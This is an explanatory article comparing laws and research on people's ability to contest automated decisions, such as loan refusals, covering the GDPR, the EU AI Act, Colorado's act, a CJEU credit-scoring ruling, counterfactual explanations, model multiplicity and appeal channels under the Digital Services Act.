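| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 (in force since November 2021) | The individual affected | Automated decisions with a major influence on rights and interests | Not expressly; she may refuse a solely automated decision | None in the statute | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies; courts |
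| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 (in force since March 2024) | The person whose data the organisation processes | Fully automated decisions with a significant effect, with wide exceptions | The organisation must drop the decision or involve a human, unless it has just cause | 30 days, extendable | Personal Information Protection Commission |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Consumers, employees and job applicants | Adverse decisions that an automated output materially influenced, in seven areas | Yes, "to the extent commercially reasonable" | 30 days for the notice; none for the review | Attorney general alone |
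| California: privacy regulations (duties on these decisions from 1 January 2027) | California residents, including workers | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Only if the business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | 15 business days to act on an opt-out | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| EU: Platform Work Directive (national laws due by 2 December 2026) | People who work through platforms, employed or self-employed | Decisions that an automated system makes or supports | Yes | Two weeks to answer a request for review | Data-protection and labour authorities; courts |
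| EU: Consumer Credit Directive (applies from 20 November 2026) | Consumers applying for credit | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Yes | None for the review | National authorities |

The most important difference, shown in the third column, is how large a part the machine must play in the decision. Brazil, Quebec, China, South Korea and California attach their strongest rights to decisions that a machine makes alone or almost alone. A bank in those places can weaken or remove an applicant's right by having an employee genuinely consider each refusal, as under Article 22 of the GDPR. Colorado and the two EU directives also cover decisions that a system influences or supports, so the employee's involvement doesn't remove the right.

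### Colorado's new act

Under the Colorado act, an output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking the applicant. The seven areas are education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. The act treats some sectors differently, including most insurers and health-care organisations, and excludes fraud-prevention tools.

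Suppose a bank in Denver refuses the applicant after an employee has read her file and weighed the model's score. Within 30 days, the bank must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the system played. A notice under federal credit law is enough if it contains the same information. She can then ask how to correct inaccurate data. This includes the repaid debt but not the score or any other prediction.

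She can also ask for a human to reconsider the refusal. The act sets more detailed requirements for this reviewer than the GDPR does. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. A reviewer who only looked at the score again would not meet these requirements.

The weak point is the phrase "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the act doesn't define. A lender that refuses a thousand applications a week could argue that it can't afford to review them all. The attorney general must adopt rules on the review by 1 January 2027, and those rules may settle how far lenders can rely on that argument.

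If the bank ignores her request, she can't sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. That is very little for a law covering lenders, landlords and employers across a state, so the attorney general is unlikely to pursue a single borrower's complaint unless it points to a wider problem.

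Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI might delay the law's start date. In July, National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) still gave that date as 1 January 2027.

### Asking for a review, or refusing the machine

Brazil gives people a right to request a review of automated decisions, but the review can itself be automated. The law's 2018 text provided for review by a natural person. A government measure removed those words, Congress voted in 2019 to restore a human reviewer, and President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change. A second automated run can still help a loan applicant if the bank has corrected her file first. If the model itself is flawed, it will probably produce the same answer.

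Quebec does more to ensure that someone listens to the person affected. On request, the organisation must tell her what data it used and the main reasons for the decision. She must also be able to put her observations to an employee who is in a position to review it. The right covers even trivial decisions, because the law sets no threshold of significance. The statute doesn't expressly oblige the employee to reconsider the decision or answer her, so her position resembles the one she would have under a procedural standard, but with better information.

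China, South Korea and California rely more on letting people refuse automation. The Chinese statute contains no right to a review on the merits, and *Approaches adopted to the “right to contest” AI decisions* (Svetlichnaya, 2025) concludes that China lacks an explicit mechanism for contesting AI decisions. However, Article 24 lets a person demand an explanation of a decision with a major influence on her interests, and refuse to have an organisation make such a decision solely by automated means. Article 50 requires organisations to provide a convenient way to exercise these rights, and lets her sue if one rejects her request. The statute doesn't explicitly require a person to make the decision after she refuses, so it is less clear what the organisation must do then.

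In South Korea, when a person validly refuses an automated decision, the organisation must stop applying it or process the case again with human involvement. People can't refuse decisions based on their consent, a law or a contract, but they can ask for an explanation. The GDPR, by contrast, gives people the right to contest specifically when a decision is based on consent or a contract. A Korean borrower can instead use the country's credit-information law to ask how an automated evaluation worked, submit information in their favour, and have inaccurate data corrected and the result recalculated. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but it mainly places duties on organisations that develop and supply AI.

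California's privacy agency adopted the state's rules in 2025, when Urban chaired its board. A business that uses automation to replace human judgement in a significant decision must let people opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a qualified human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. This gives a business that wants to use its model for everyone a reason to offer an appeal. For many hiring decisions, a business need not offer either if the system works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Borrowers may gain little, because the underlying privacy statute exempts data that federal financial-privacy law already covers. The statute also doesn't apply to government agencies.

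### Two EU directives for workers and borrowers

The Platform Work Directive is the most demanding law in the table, but it protects only people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and reasoned reply. Her representatives can make the request for her if national law allows it. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. These requirements come close to what Kaminski and Urban call a substantive rule. But a directive generally reaches private companies only through national legislation, so a courier needs to find out whether her country has passed its own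 law and what it requires.

The Consumer Credit Directive deals directly with the refused loan. Svetlichnaya describes how the European Commission proposed a right to contest the creditworthiness assessment and the decision, which the final text of 2023 replaced with a right to ask the creditor to review both. The applicant also has rights to human intervention, an explanation and a chance to give her point of view, though the new wording sounds weaker than the proposal. The right to a review applies whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing, so she can ask the bank to look again even if an employee read her file and missed the repaid debt. The directive doesn't cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000.

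### Why Article 86 of the AI Act stops at an explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers decisions in which a human took part. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but she can't use Article 86 to make the organisation reconsider.

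This is because the AI Act regulates AI systems largely as products, which suppliers must test and document before selling them and which authorities then monitor. The Commission's 2021 proposal gave affected people no individual rights. The European Parliament pressed for some during the negotiations, and the final Act includes a right to an explanation and a right to complain to a supervisory authority about breaches. Its preamble assumes that people already have effective remedies under other laws, and presents the explanation as a basis for using them.

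That assumption often fails. Suppose an employer's staff seriously consider an AI ranking and then reject a candidate. Article 86 may entitle her to learn how the ranking affected the outcome, but Article 22 of the GDPR gives her no right to contest the rejection. The explanation helps her only if it reveals something that another law forbids, such as discrimination.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with more members than the EU, did something similar in its AI convention. As Svetlichnaya recounts, an early draft called for "an effective possibility of contesting" the use of a system or its decisions. The final version places duties on states, asking them to ensure that people get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to an authority.

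The 2026 amendments to the AI Act appear to have kept Article 86's starting date of 2 August 2026. These amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law separately from the GDPR proposals and entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They postpone Chapter III's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

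It is less clear whether a person can use Article 86 yet. Chapter III also contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and an organisation could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until those rules take effect. The person could answer that the article refers to a list that already exists, and that a delay meant to give companies time to prepare their systems is no reason to withhold an explanation. Until a court or regulator settles the point, an organisation would be unwise to assume it has no duty to explain before December 2027.

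### Routes that don't depend on automation

A person with none of these rights can still use laws that apply whether or not a decision was automated. Against a public body, the main one is judicial review. Landau and colleagues note that the US Constitution often requires government to let people challenge decisions about them. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* stresses that the Supreme Court requires notice people can understand, which is difficult to provide when a system is opaque. The Houston teachers brought a constitutional challenge when they could not examine the scores that threatened their jobs.

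Keller adds that a lawsuit can uncover information that other requests don't. Freedom-of-information and data-access laws generally cover only existing records, with exceptions for trade secrets. A judge supervising disclosure can order more than these laws require. But a claim takes money and expertise, and judicial review won't settle whether the applicant deserved the benefit. Judicial review also rarely helps against a bank, because private companies don't usually have to meet the fairness standards that bind public authorities.

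Discrimination law applies to private companies and gives people a ground for challenging the substance of a decision. In many countries, it forbids treating someone worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. It also forbids practices that look neutral but put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Proving that a practice has this effect usually takes data about many applicants, which the bank holds. In the United States, an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give cases about such practices low priority, although private claims remain possible under some statutes.

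Colorado left its discrimination law in place when it narrowed its AI Act. Courts there must divide fault between the company that built a system and the company that used it, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. These rules don't help an applicant whose only complaint is about an outdated debt.

For her, American credit-reporting law may be the best route. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to notify her of its decision within 30 days of a completed application and to give the main reasons for a refusal, or tell her that she can ask for them. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to know which agency supplied it and to get a free copy. She can dispute the debt with the agency, which generally has 30 days to investigate and must delete or correct anything it finds inaccurate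 or can't verify. If it doesn't, she can sue it herself. But these laws don't make the lender reopen its decision, so she will probably have to apply again once the agency has corrected her file.

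## Giving people the evidence a challenge needs

To use any of these rights, the refused borrower has to know that an automated system decided her application, what data about her it used, how those data led to a refusal, and what would count as a mistake. If she doesn't know that a model was involved, she won't think to ask for the review that the law provides for automated decisions, and she won't find the repaid debt unless she can see her file.

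The GDPR covers the first three. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to tell people that it makes solely automated decisions about them, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". It must generally do this when it collects their data, so the bank may have put the information in a privacy notice that she clicked past weeks before the refusal. After the refusal, she can use Article 15 to request the information again and get a copy of her data. The regulation does not define what counts as a mistake. If the bank tells her that the model gave her a score of 0.86, she still needs to know that the cut-off was 0.90, and whether the bank will reverse a refusal that came from an outdated record.

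### What the Court of Justice requires an explanation to contain

For years it was unclear how much "meaningful information" an organisation had to provide. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered much of that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. Her credit score was in fact good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

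The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic to CK. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already disclosed. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. In October 2019 a federal court held that this information did not let her understand how the agency had predicted her behaviour. That ruling became final, but the city council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided the agency had already told her enough.

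CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to work out what the agency should hand over. It appointed an expert, who said the agency should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which it treated different data alike. The expert also called for a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna judges then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

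According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Simply handing over an algorithm doesn't satisfy this duty, because an algorithm isn't concise or intelligible enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. In the loan example, the bank might explain that an unpaid debt lowered the applicant's estimate from 0.93 to 0.86, and she would recognise the mistake at once.

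An organisation that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the organisation's interests against the applicant's. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

A company therefore can't decide for itself what to withhold. But if the judge sides with the company, the applicant will never see the secret part, and a judge who doesn't know her circumstances may not notice its errors. The procedure is also slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment explaining what it meant. Someone who needs a loan this month has to rely on the bank to explain its decision without a court order.

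The duty to explain the logic is clearest for solely automated decisions. If an employee meaningfully reviewed the refusal, the applicant can still get a copy of her data, but her claim to an explanation of the model is weaker, unless Article 86 of the AI Act applies.

### Scores that Houston's teachers could not check

Houston's school district ended teachers' contracts using scores that estimated, from test results, how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress. The software company, SAS, withheld its equations and code even from the district.

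In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court considered whether the district had given teachers due process. The teachers' expert testified that nobody could verify a score without the company's equations, code and assumptions, and the district did not check the scores itself. The judge noted that a simple data-entry mistake could make a score wrong. Even a teacher who found an error could not have expected a prompt correction, because rerunning the analysis might have changed other teachers' scores too.

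The court refused to dismiss the teachers' due-process claim, and the district settled before trial. It agreed not to use such scores to end teachers' contracts while the scores remained unverifiable.

The judge did not order SAS to publish anything, but if the company kept its secret, a public employer might not be able to use the score to dismiss people. This approach avoids the balancing exercise in the Austrian case, and it gives a public body a reason to ask, before buying a system, whether people can check it. It would not help the refused borrower, because due process does not bind a private bank.

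### What a counterfactual explanation can reveal

The Court of Justice's suggestion about different data resembles a counterfactual explanation, such as "$5,000 more income would have secured the loan." The method starts from the applicant's record $\tilde{x}$ and looks for the most similar record $x_c$ that receives the opposite decision. A computer can find one by trying different inputs, so the bank doesn't have to reveal how its model works. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who popularised the method in 2017, claimed that "counterfactuals could be helpful for contesting decisions" because they identify the factors that mattered.

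Huang and Grote, who quote that claim, find that it holds only if the person receives the right counterfactual. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved her if her debts had been below $4,000. She knows they are already below that because she repaid one, so the bank's record must be wrong. But the software could just as well have produced a counterfactual about her income, which would have been true but no use to her. It is easier and more reliable for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

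Counterfactuals are more useful for exposing discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have been offered an interview had he been white, he may need no further evidence to demand a review. But someone has to test for this. A model might treat Black women, white women and Black men the same and still favour white men, so changing only the race or only the sex on a Black woman's application would not reveal the problem. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to try. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can also leave out the embarrassing ones, a practice the philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

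A counterfactual can also show a person which of the model's assumptions doesn't fit him. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would have predicted otherwise if he ate meat. This is reasonable in general, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But this man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so he has a good argument that the model is wrong about him if he knows enough medicine to make it.

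### Why the error may belong to someone else

Freiesleben and colleagues give a more formal reason for doubting that explanations are enough. They distinguish four levels of contestability, from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid. | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features warranted approval under the bank's own rule. | Wrong data; disagreement among equally good models |
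| Somewhere contestability | The bank decides wrongly for her or for someone similar. | A counterfactual or an Anchor, combined with a correct rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for her or for someone similar. | LIME, combined with a correct rule of thumb |

Only the first two give the bank a reason to reverse its decision to refuse her. Most models make some errors, so an error in a similar case is weak evidence of an error in hers.

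Their example from a German dataset of 1,000 credit records shows how an explanation supports the lower levels. A model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This conflicts with the rule of thumb that nearly identical people should get the same decision, and with the expectation that asking for more money should not help.

LIME, another common method, generates records similar to the applicant's, collects the model's estimates for them and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving each feature a weight. For the same applicant, the requested amount had a positive weight, again suggesting that a larger loan improved the chances of approval.

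These results don't establish who was misjudged. A few numbers illustrate the paper's counterexample. Suppose that one feature, between 0 and 1, equals a person's true probability of repaying, and that the bank's cut-off for approval is 0.5. A faulty model doubles this number for people below 0.5, and gives everyone else two minus twice the number. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while someone at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. The refused applicant can fairly complain that the bank treated two similar people differently, but the mistake was approving the other person, since both of their true probabilities are below the cut-off.

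A conflict with LIME can be even weaker evidence. At 0.60, the same model's estimates fall as the true probability rises. This is clearly wrong, but the model still correctly approves everyone nearby.

The argument about Anchors is less convincing. An Anchor is a set of conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision, such as refusing anyone with a poor current account who wants a loan for more than 31 months. A lender might believe that good savings are enough to justify such a loan. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this conflict, too, shows only that there is an error near the applicant's case, not necessarily in it. But if the lender's rule is correct and covers the applicant, the model should have approved her. The paper's counterexample uses a rule that doesn't cover the person concerned.

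The German example also comes from a model that the researchers deliberately let overfit, so it learned accidental details of its training data. It was right about 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. A model in use at a bank should produce fewer absurd results. Still, if a bank learns that an applicant would have got the loan by asking for 38 more, it has good reason to look at the case again. Such evidence fits Huang and Grote's lower standard, a serious possibility of error. Huang and Grote also accept discrimination as a ground for a challenge, which Freiesleben and colleagues mostly set aside to focus on accuracy.

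### Wrong data and missing facts

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. The simplest is evidence that the data was wrong. The applicant shows that she repaid the debt, the bank removes it and runs the model again, and the estimate rises from 0.86 to 0.93, which puts her above the cut-off. This argument assumes the model is right about the corrected record, but a bank that rejected that assumption would be admitting that it shouldn't rely on the model at all.

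To make this argument, she needs the data the bank used and the result with the corrected data. She needs the new result because correcting an error doesn't always change the outcome. If the estimate had risen only to 0.88, the refusal would have stood even though the record was wrong.

The second kind is "overruling evidence", meaning facts that were not among the model's inputs. Suppose her file is correct and the model gives her 0.86, but she has just signed a contract for a much better-paid job, and the model has no field for future employment. A loan officer would take the contract into account, and the bank should too, since beliefs ought to reflect all the available evidence. Such evidence is often the closest she can get to proving she would have repaid.

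In practice, the bank has no model that includes the contract, so someone has to judge whether the contract raises her chances above 0.90, and it becomes her responsibility to explain why it does. She will also submit only evidence that helps her, so a reviewer may reasonably discount it.

Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that additional evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof holds for a cut-off of 0.5, but can fail at the bank's 0.90. If 100 applicants all appear to have a 0.91 chance of repaying, the bank approves them all and can expect to be wrong about 9. If new evidence then shows that 50 have a 0.93 chance and the other 50 have a 0.89 chance, the bank refuses the second group, of whom 44 or 45 would have repaid, and the expected number of wrong decisions rises to 48. The bank is still better off by its own standard, because a cut-off of 0.90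 implies that one default is as bad as refusing nine people who would have repaid. Extra evidence therefore serves the bank's aims on average, but doesn't always reduce the number of people the bank misjudges.

### When equally good models disagree

The third kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity. Developers make many choices that the data don't settle, including the random numbers they use to start training. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but give different results for some individuals. If the bank's model led to her refusal, but other models that are just as good would have led to approval, the refusal looks partly like bad luck.

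Suppose that the bank trains 100 such models and runs her application through each. Thirty approve it and 70 refuse. Under the bank's rule, her true features warrant either approval or refusal. If they warrant approval, 70 models are wrong about her, and if they warrant refusal, 30 are. At least 30 are therefore wrong in either case, and a model picked at random has at least a 0.30 chance of being wrong about her. In general,

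$$P(\hat{d}(x) \neq d(x)) \geq \min\{P(\hat{d}(x)=1),\ P(\hat{d}(x)=0)\},$$

where $d(x)$ is the decision her true features warrant, $\hat{d}(x)$ is a model's decision, 1 means approval and 0 means refusal. The probability is taken over random draws of the model. With 100 models, the smaller share is an estimate of the bound, and on average slightly too low.

The theorem assumes that the bank's model was a random draw from the same process and that the data on her file are correct. The second assumption fails here because the file still lists a debt she has repaid, so the 30–70 split describes somebody with more debt than she has. The bank has to correct the record before counting again, and perhaps 95 of the models will then approve her.

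If the file was already correct, the bank can argue that it had a reason for choosing its model, such as better performance on recent loans or easier monitoring. It can also point out that 70 models give the same result, so a majority vote would have refused her too. Finally, it can say that her case is close, with most estimates just below or just above 0.90, and that any cut-off produces cases like this.

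The bank's best answer is that the 0.30 bound covers mistakes in both directions, so it is not the probability that *this refusal* was wrong. If she should have been refused, the 30 models that approved her are the mistaken ones, and the bank's decision was correct. Her refusal is wrong only if her features warranted approval, and the theorem gives no probability for that. An applicant whom 70 models approve and 30 refuse has the same bound of 0.30, but he has no reason to complain if the bank approved him.

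A split vote is therefore a better reason to review a refusal than to reverse it. It shows that the bank's data and methods don't settle her case, and a human reviewer may find something that does. A unanimous vote can still be wrong, since all 100 models were trained on the same data and may share the same mistake. The test also takes a lot of work. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that the bank would have to train many models and make each one meet its fairness and accountability standards.

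### Letting the applicant test the model

An applicant who could run her own tests would depend less on what the bank chose to tell her. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which would let her enter a limited number of alternative records and see the results. Huang and Grote also want people to be able to test several counterfactuals of their own, but they would limit the number of queries because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. They also suggest case workers to help people decide what to ask. Someone with bipolar disorder, for instance, may not realise that his condition could have affected his result on a personality test an employer's software used to reject him.

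*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out the most detailed version of this idea. It proposes "evidentiary rights" to check that the system used correct data, to compare one's treatment with that of similar people, and to test whether different inputs would have changed the result. The applicant would have 30 days to request access and could submit up to 50 queries. The bank would have to run them on the same version of the model it used when it refused her. If it had not kept that version, there would be a presumption in her favour. She would see scores but not the model's internal workings. If a change that should not matter moved her from refusal to approval, or shifted her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, she would have grounds for an appeal and the bank would have to justify the difference. Stewart describes these figures as starting points for regulators to adjust.

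Stewart gives the example of Maria, a 58-year-old engineer. A hiring system scored her at 0.42, below the 0.60 she needed. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raised the score to 0.71. This suggests age discrimination, though the employer could reply that the later date also implies a different amount of experience. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should be irrelevant, and would let whoever hears the appeal decide.

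A dishonest company could make its test system behave better than the real one. Stewart proposes that regulators test without warning, with penalties for companies that treat test queries differently. Applicants could also misuse the test system to learn how to get approved, but Stewart argues that 50 queries reveal little about a model with dozens of inputs.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of this. The right to express a point of view supports submitting missing facts, and they think the right to an explanation may cover what-if access and information about disagreement between models. The CJEU ruling supports only part of that reading. It entitles the applicant to learn which data the organisation used and how. The Court said the organisation might also tell her what effect different data would have had, but it did not require the organisation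 to let her run tests herself.

### Five ways a challenge can fail, and 168 legal cases

Stewart's case for evidentiary rights begins with a taxonomy of contestation failures, each of which needs a different solution. Applied to the refused loan, they are:

1. Opacity: the bank gives no reason for the refusal.
2. Explanation without evidence: the bank blames her debts, but she can't check the figure it used.
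3. Evidence without a forum: she can prove that she repaid the debt but has nowhere to send the proof.
4. A forum without standards: someone reads her appeal, but no rule determines when it should succeed.
5. Standards without remedies: the reviewer agrees that the record is wrong and nothing changes.

He argues that researchers and legislators have focused on opacity, and that evidentiary rights would address the second failure. To support this, he examined 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in 19 countries, covering employment, housing, health care, criminal justice, public benefits, credit and online platforms. He found them in legal databases, regulators' published enforcement actions, academic surveys, journalism and campaign groups' case lists. He included a case only if an algorithm had played a material part in a harmful decision that someone then formally challenged.

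Of the 120 cases that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), while those without it succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%). That one success followed a mass lockout from California unemployment benefits, which officials reversed after a public outcry. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Four people received detailed explanations but no access to evidence, and all four lost.

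Stewart warns that these figures don't show that access to evidence causes success. Lawyers may turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may grant access more readily when a claim already looks strong. Companies may also settle once damaging evidence emerges.

The way he selected and classified cases makes the association even harder to interpret. He took consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above $50,000 from the regulators' records, and nearly all of these count as successes under his definition. Regulators can also compel companies to produce evidence, so these cases add to the number in which access and success go together. When access was unclear, he recorded it as partial if the claim was specific enough to test and as absent if it was vague, so stronger claims were more likely to count as having evidence. In some disputes, the person was fighting for access itself.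 He recorded CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet as a success with full access, although she had spent years trying to obtain the information.

The data also contain errors. One researcher coded every case, though he recoded 50 of them two weeks later with similar results. The number of resolved cases without access is 11 in one table, 13 in another and 14 in the full case list. Three cases that the text describes as failures *despite* access appear in that list as having none. Stewart says six lawsuits against online platforms show that evidence isn't always enough, because Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, defeated them all despite full scrutiny of the algorithms. But the Supreme Court decided one, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, under anti-terrorism law, and sent another, *Gonzalez v. Google*, back without ruling on Section 230. Lower courts had dismissed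 both before the plaintiffs could demand evidence from the companies. The data also omit the Houston teachers' case, which would have fitted Stewart's criteria well.

Challenges made without evidence have a low success rate however the cases are counted, but the rate comes from a handful of cases. A legislator can't use it to estimate how many more people would win if they could test the model. Stewart's stronger argument, which doesn't depend on the numbers, is that a challenge should fail because the evidence is against it rather than because the person had no way to obtain any.

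## Opening an appeal channel that people use

A borrower who can prove that she repaid her debt still needs somewhere to send the proof. Whoever opens an appeal channel has to decide who may file, how, at what cost, by what deadline and with whose help, and whether the decision stands during the appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, covers most of these choices in unusual detail. It applies to online platforms' decisions, including many made by software, to remove or restrict posts and accounts. It also requires platforms to publish figures on complaints, which give outsiders some idea of how people use the channel.

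### From a removed photograph to an outside body

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a photographer in Czechia who takes artistic nudes. Facebook removed one of the pictures, although the photographer had blurred the nipples in line with Meta's rules.

Under Article 17 of the DSA, a platform that removes a post must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must explain what the platform did and on what facts, which law or platform rule it relied on, whether it used automation to find or judge the post, and how the user can challenge the decision.

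The photographer could then complain to Facebook. Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to run a free electronic complaint system that users can access for at least six months after the decision. A platform may automate its first decision entirely, but it can't decide the complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. Software may still sort complaints and suggest answers, so the rule protects users only if the staff examine the cases themselves.

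Article 21 also lets users take a dispute to an independent body outside the platform without complaining to the platform first. National regulators certify these bodies, and *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counts nine of them in eight member states. Some of these authors work for one of the bodies, User Rights in Berlin, and the others work for a company that sells moderation software. Platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

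Appeals Centre Europe, another of the nine, received the photographer's dispute in December 2025. It found that the picture was within Meta's rules and recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

### Who may file, and how

A bank would probably open its appeal form only to people it has refused. Content decisions also affect people who want a post taken down, so the DSA lets them complain when a platform leaves it up. Disputes over posts left up made up 39% of the 12,400 disputes that Appeals Centre Europe accepted as eligible between April 2025 and March 2026.

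The centre received more than 24,000 disputes that year, so nearly half were ineligible. Some concerned subjects it doesn't cover, such as copyright or hacked accounts, and others contained too little information. User Rights rejected 4,281 of its 8,749 cases. These rejections waste the effort of people who may already have suffered one bad decision. By asking a few questions at the start of the form, dispute bodies could tell people sooner that their case is ineligible and direct them to the right place.

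People also have to find the form. Appeals Centre Europe suggested in its first report, which covered the period to August 2025, that public awareness depends partly on how prominently platforms point users to the outside bodies. The centre would benefit from more prominent links, but most users would probably not learn that it exists without them.

The obvious place for a bank to offer an appeal is in the refusal notice. A link there could open a form that already contains the applicant's case number and lists the debts on her file, so she only has to mark the one she has repaid. The form shouldn't require her to name the law she relies on.

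### What an appeal costs and how long it takes

Both DSA routes are free or nearly free to users (Hungary's dispute body charges a nominal fee). Platforms pay for the outside bodies, and users who lose don't have to reimburse the platform unless they clearly acted in bad faith. This removes a strong deterrent to appealing. But because users choose the body and platforms pay it, a body that often sides with users may attract more cases and fees, which is a reason for some caution about the bodies' reversal rates.

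The time people have to appeal varies widely. Under the DSA, users have at least six months to complain to the platform, while a patient in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of a US public health programme, has 65 days to ask the insurer to reconsider a denial. Los Angeles Times' *Medicare Advantage Rule Limits Reversal of Approved Hospital Stays* notes that the 65 days run from the date on the notice, so slow post leaves patients less time to appeal. Short deadlines are hardest on people who are ill or waiting for someone else to send them a document.

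The organisation needs a deadline too. Abiri recommends short, published deadlines and argues that silence should not count as a denial. Appeals Centre Europe has a stronger rule for platforms: it may decide for the user by default if a platform hasn't sent the disputed content within 30 days. But like the centre's other decisions, a default decision doesn't bind the platform, and the centre hears every week from users frustrated with the result.

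A bank could send every overdue appeal to a senior reviewer. It shouldn't grant a loan merely because it answered the appeal late, since a loan the applicant can't repay would hurt the applicant as well as the bank. A benefits office can also resume payments until it answers an overdue appeal.

### Help from officials, experts and other people affected

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to holidaymakers. The researchers showed each participant a fictional letter from city hall declaring their home an illegal holiday let. The letter was a first warning, but it mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave the recipient six weeks to object by telephone. It also disclosed that the city used an AI system in its investigations. The researchers based this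 system on one that Amsterdam had designed to help officials decide which tip-offs to pursue, but had not deployed by January 2024.

All 21 people first wanted to know why the system had picked them out. An information sheet gave them numerical weights, such as +3.87 for the street code, but they could not tell from these what they had done wrong. "Don't give me these numbers," one of them said. Most of those who knew little about AI did not want an explanation of how the model worked. People with experience of AI fairness wanted one because they could use it to make an argument.

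Participants generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen to them. Many also asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, because the city knew much more than they did. They would start by contesting their own case. They thought challenging the system itself was more realistic for a group, which could compare cases and notice repeated mistakes. They also thought having to correct the system's errors was unfair. A few wanted compensation for their time, and one proposed that officials talk to people before sending any warning.

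The study's participants described what they expected to need in an imagined dispute, and they might act differently in a real one. A few admitted that they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview. All the participants had university degrees, so people with less education may well need more help than this group asked for. Yurrita and colleagues also acknowledge that public bodies may not have the staff to provide it. Talking with everyone the system flags could cost more than the system saves.

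Jin and Salehi's interviews with 17 people in American public defence show that even professional help may not be enough. Public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer, and the software they face includes facial recognition and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. Some challenges never began because the lawyers didn't know about the software. Several participants believed that police had concealed their use of facial recognition. In other cases, a laboratory report mentioned DNA testing, but the defender didn't recognise from the wording that a program had produced the results.

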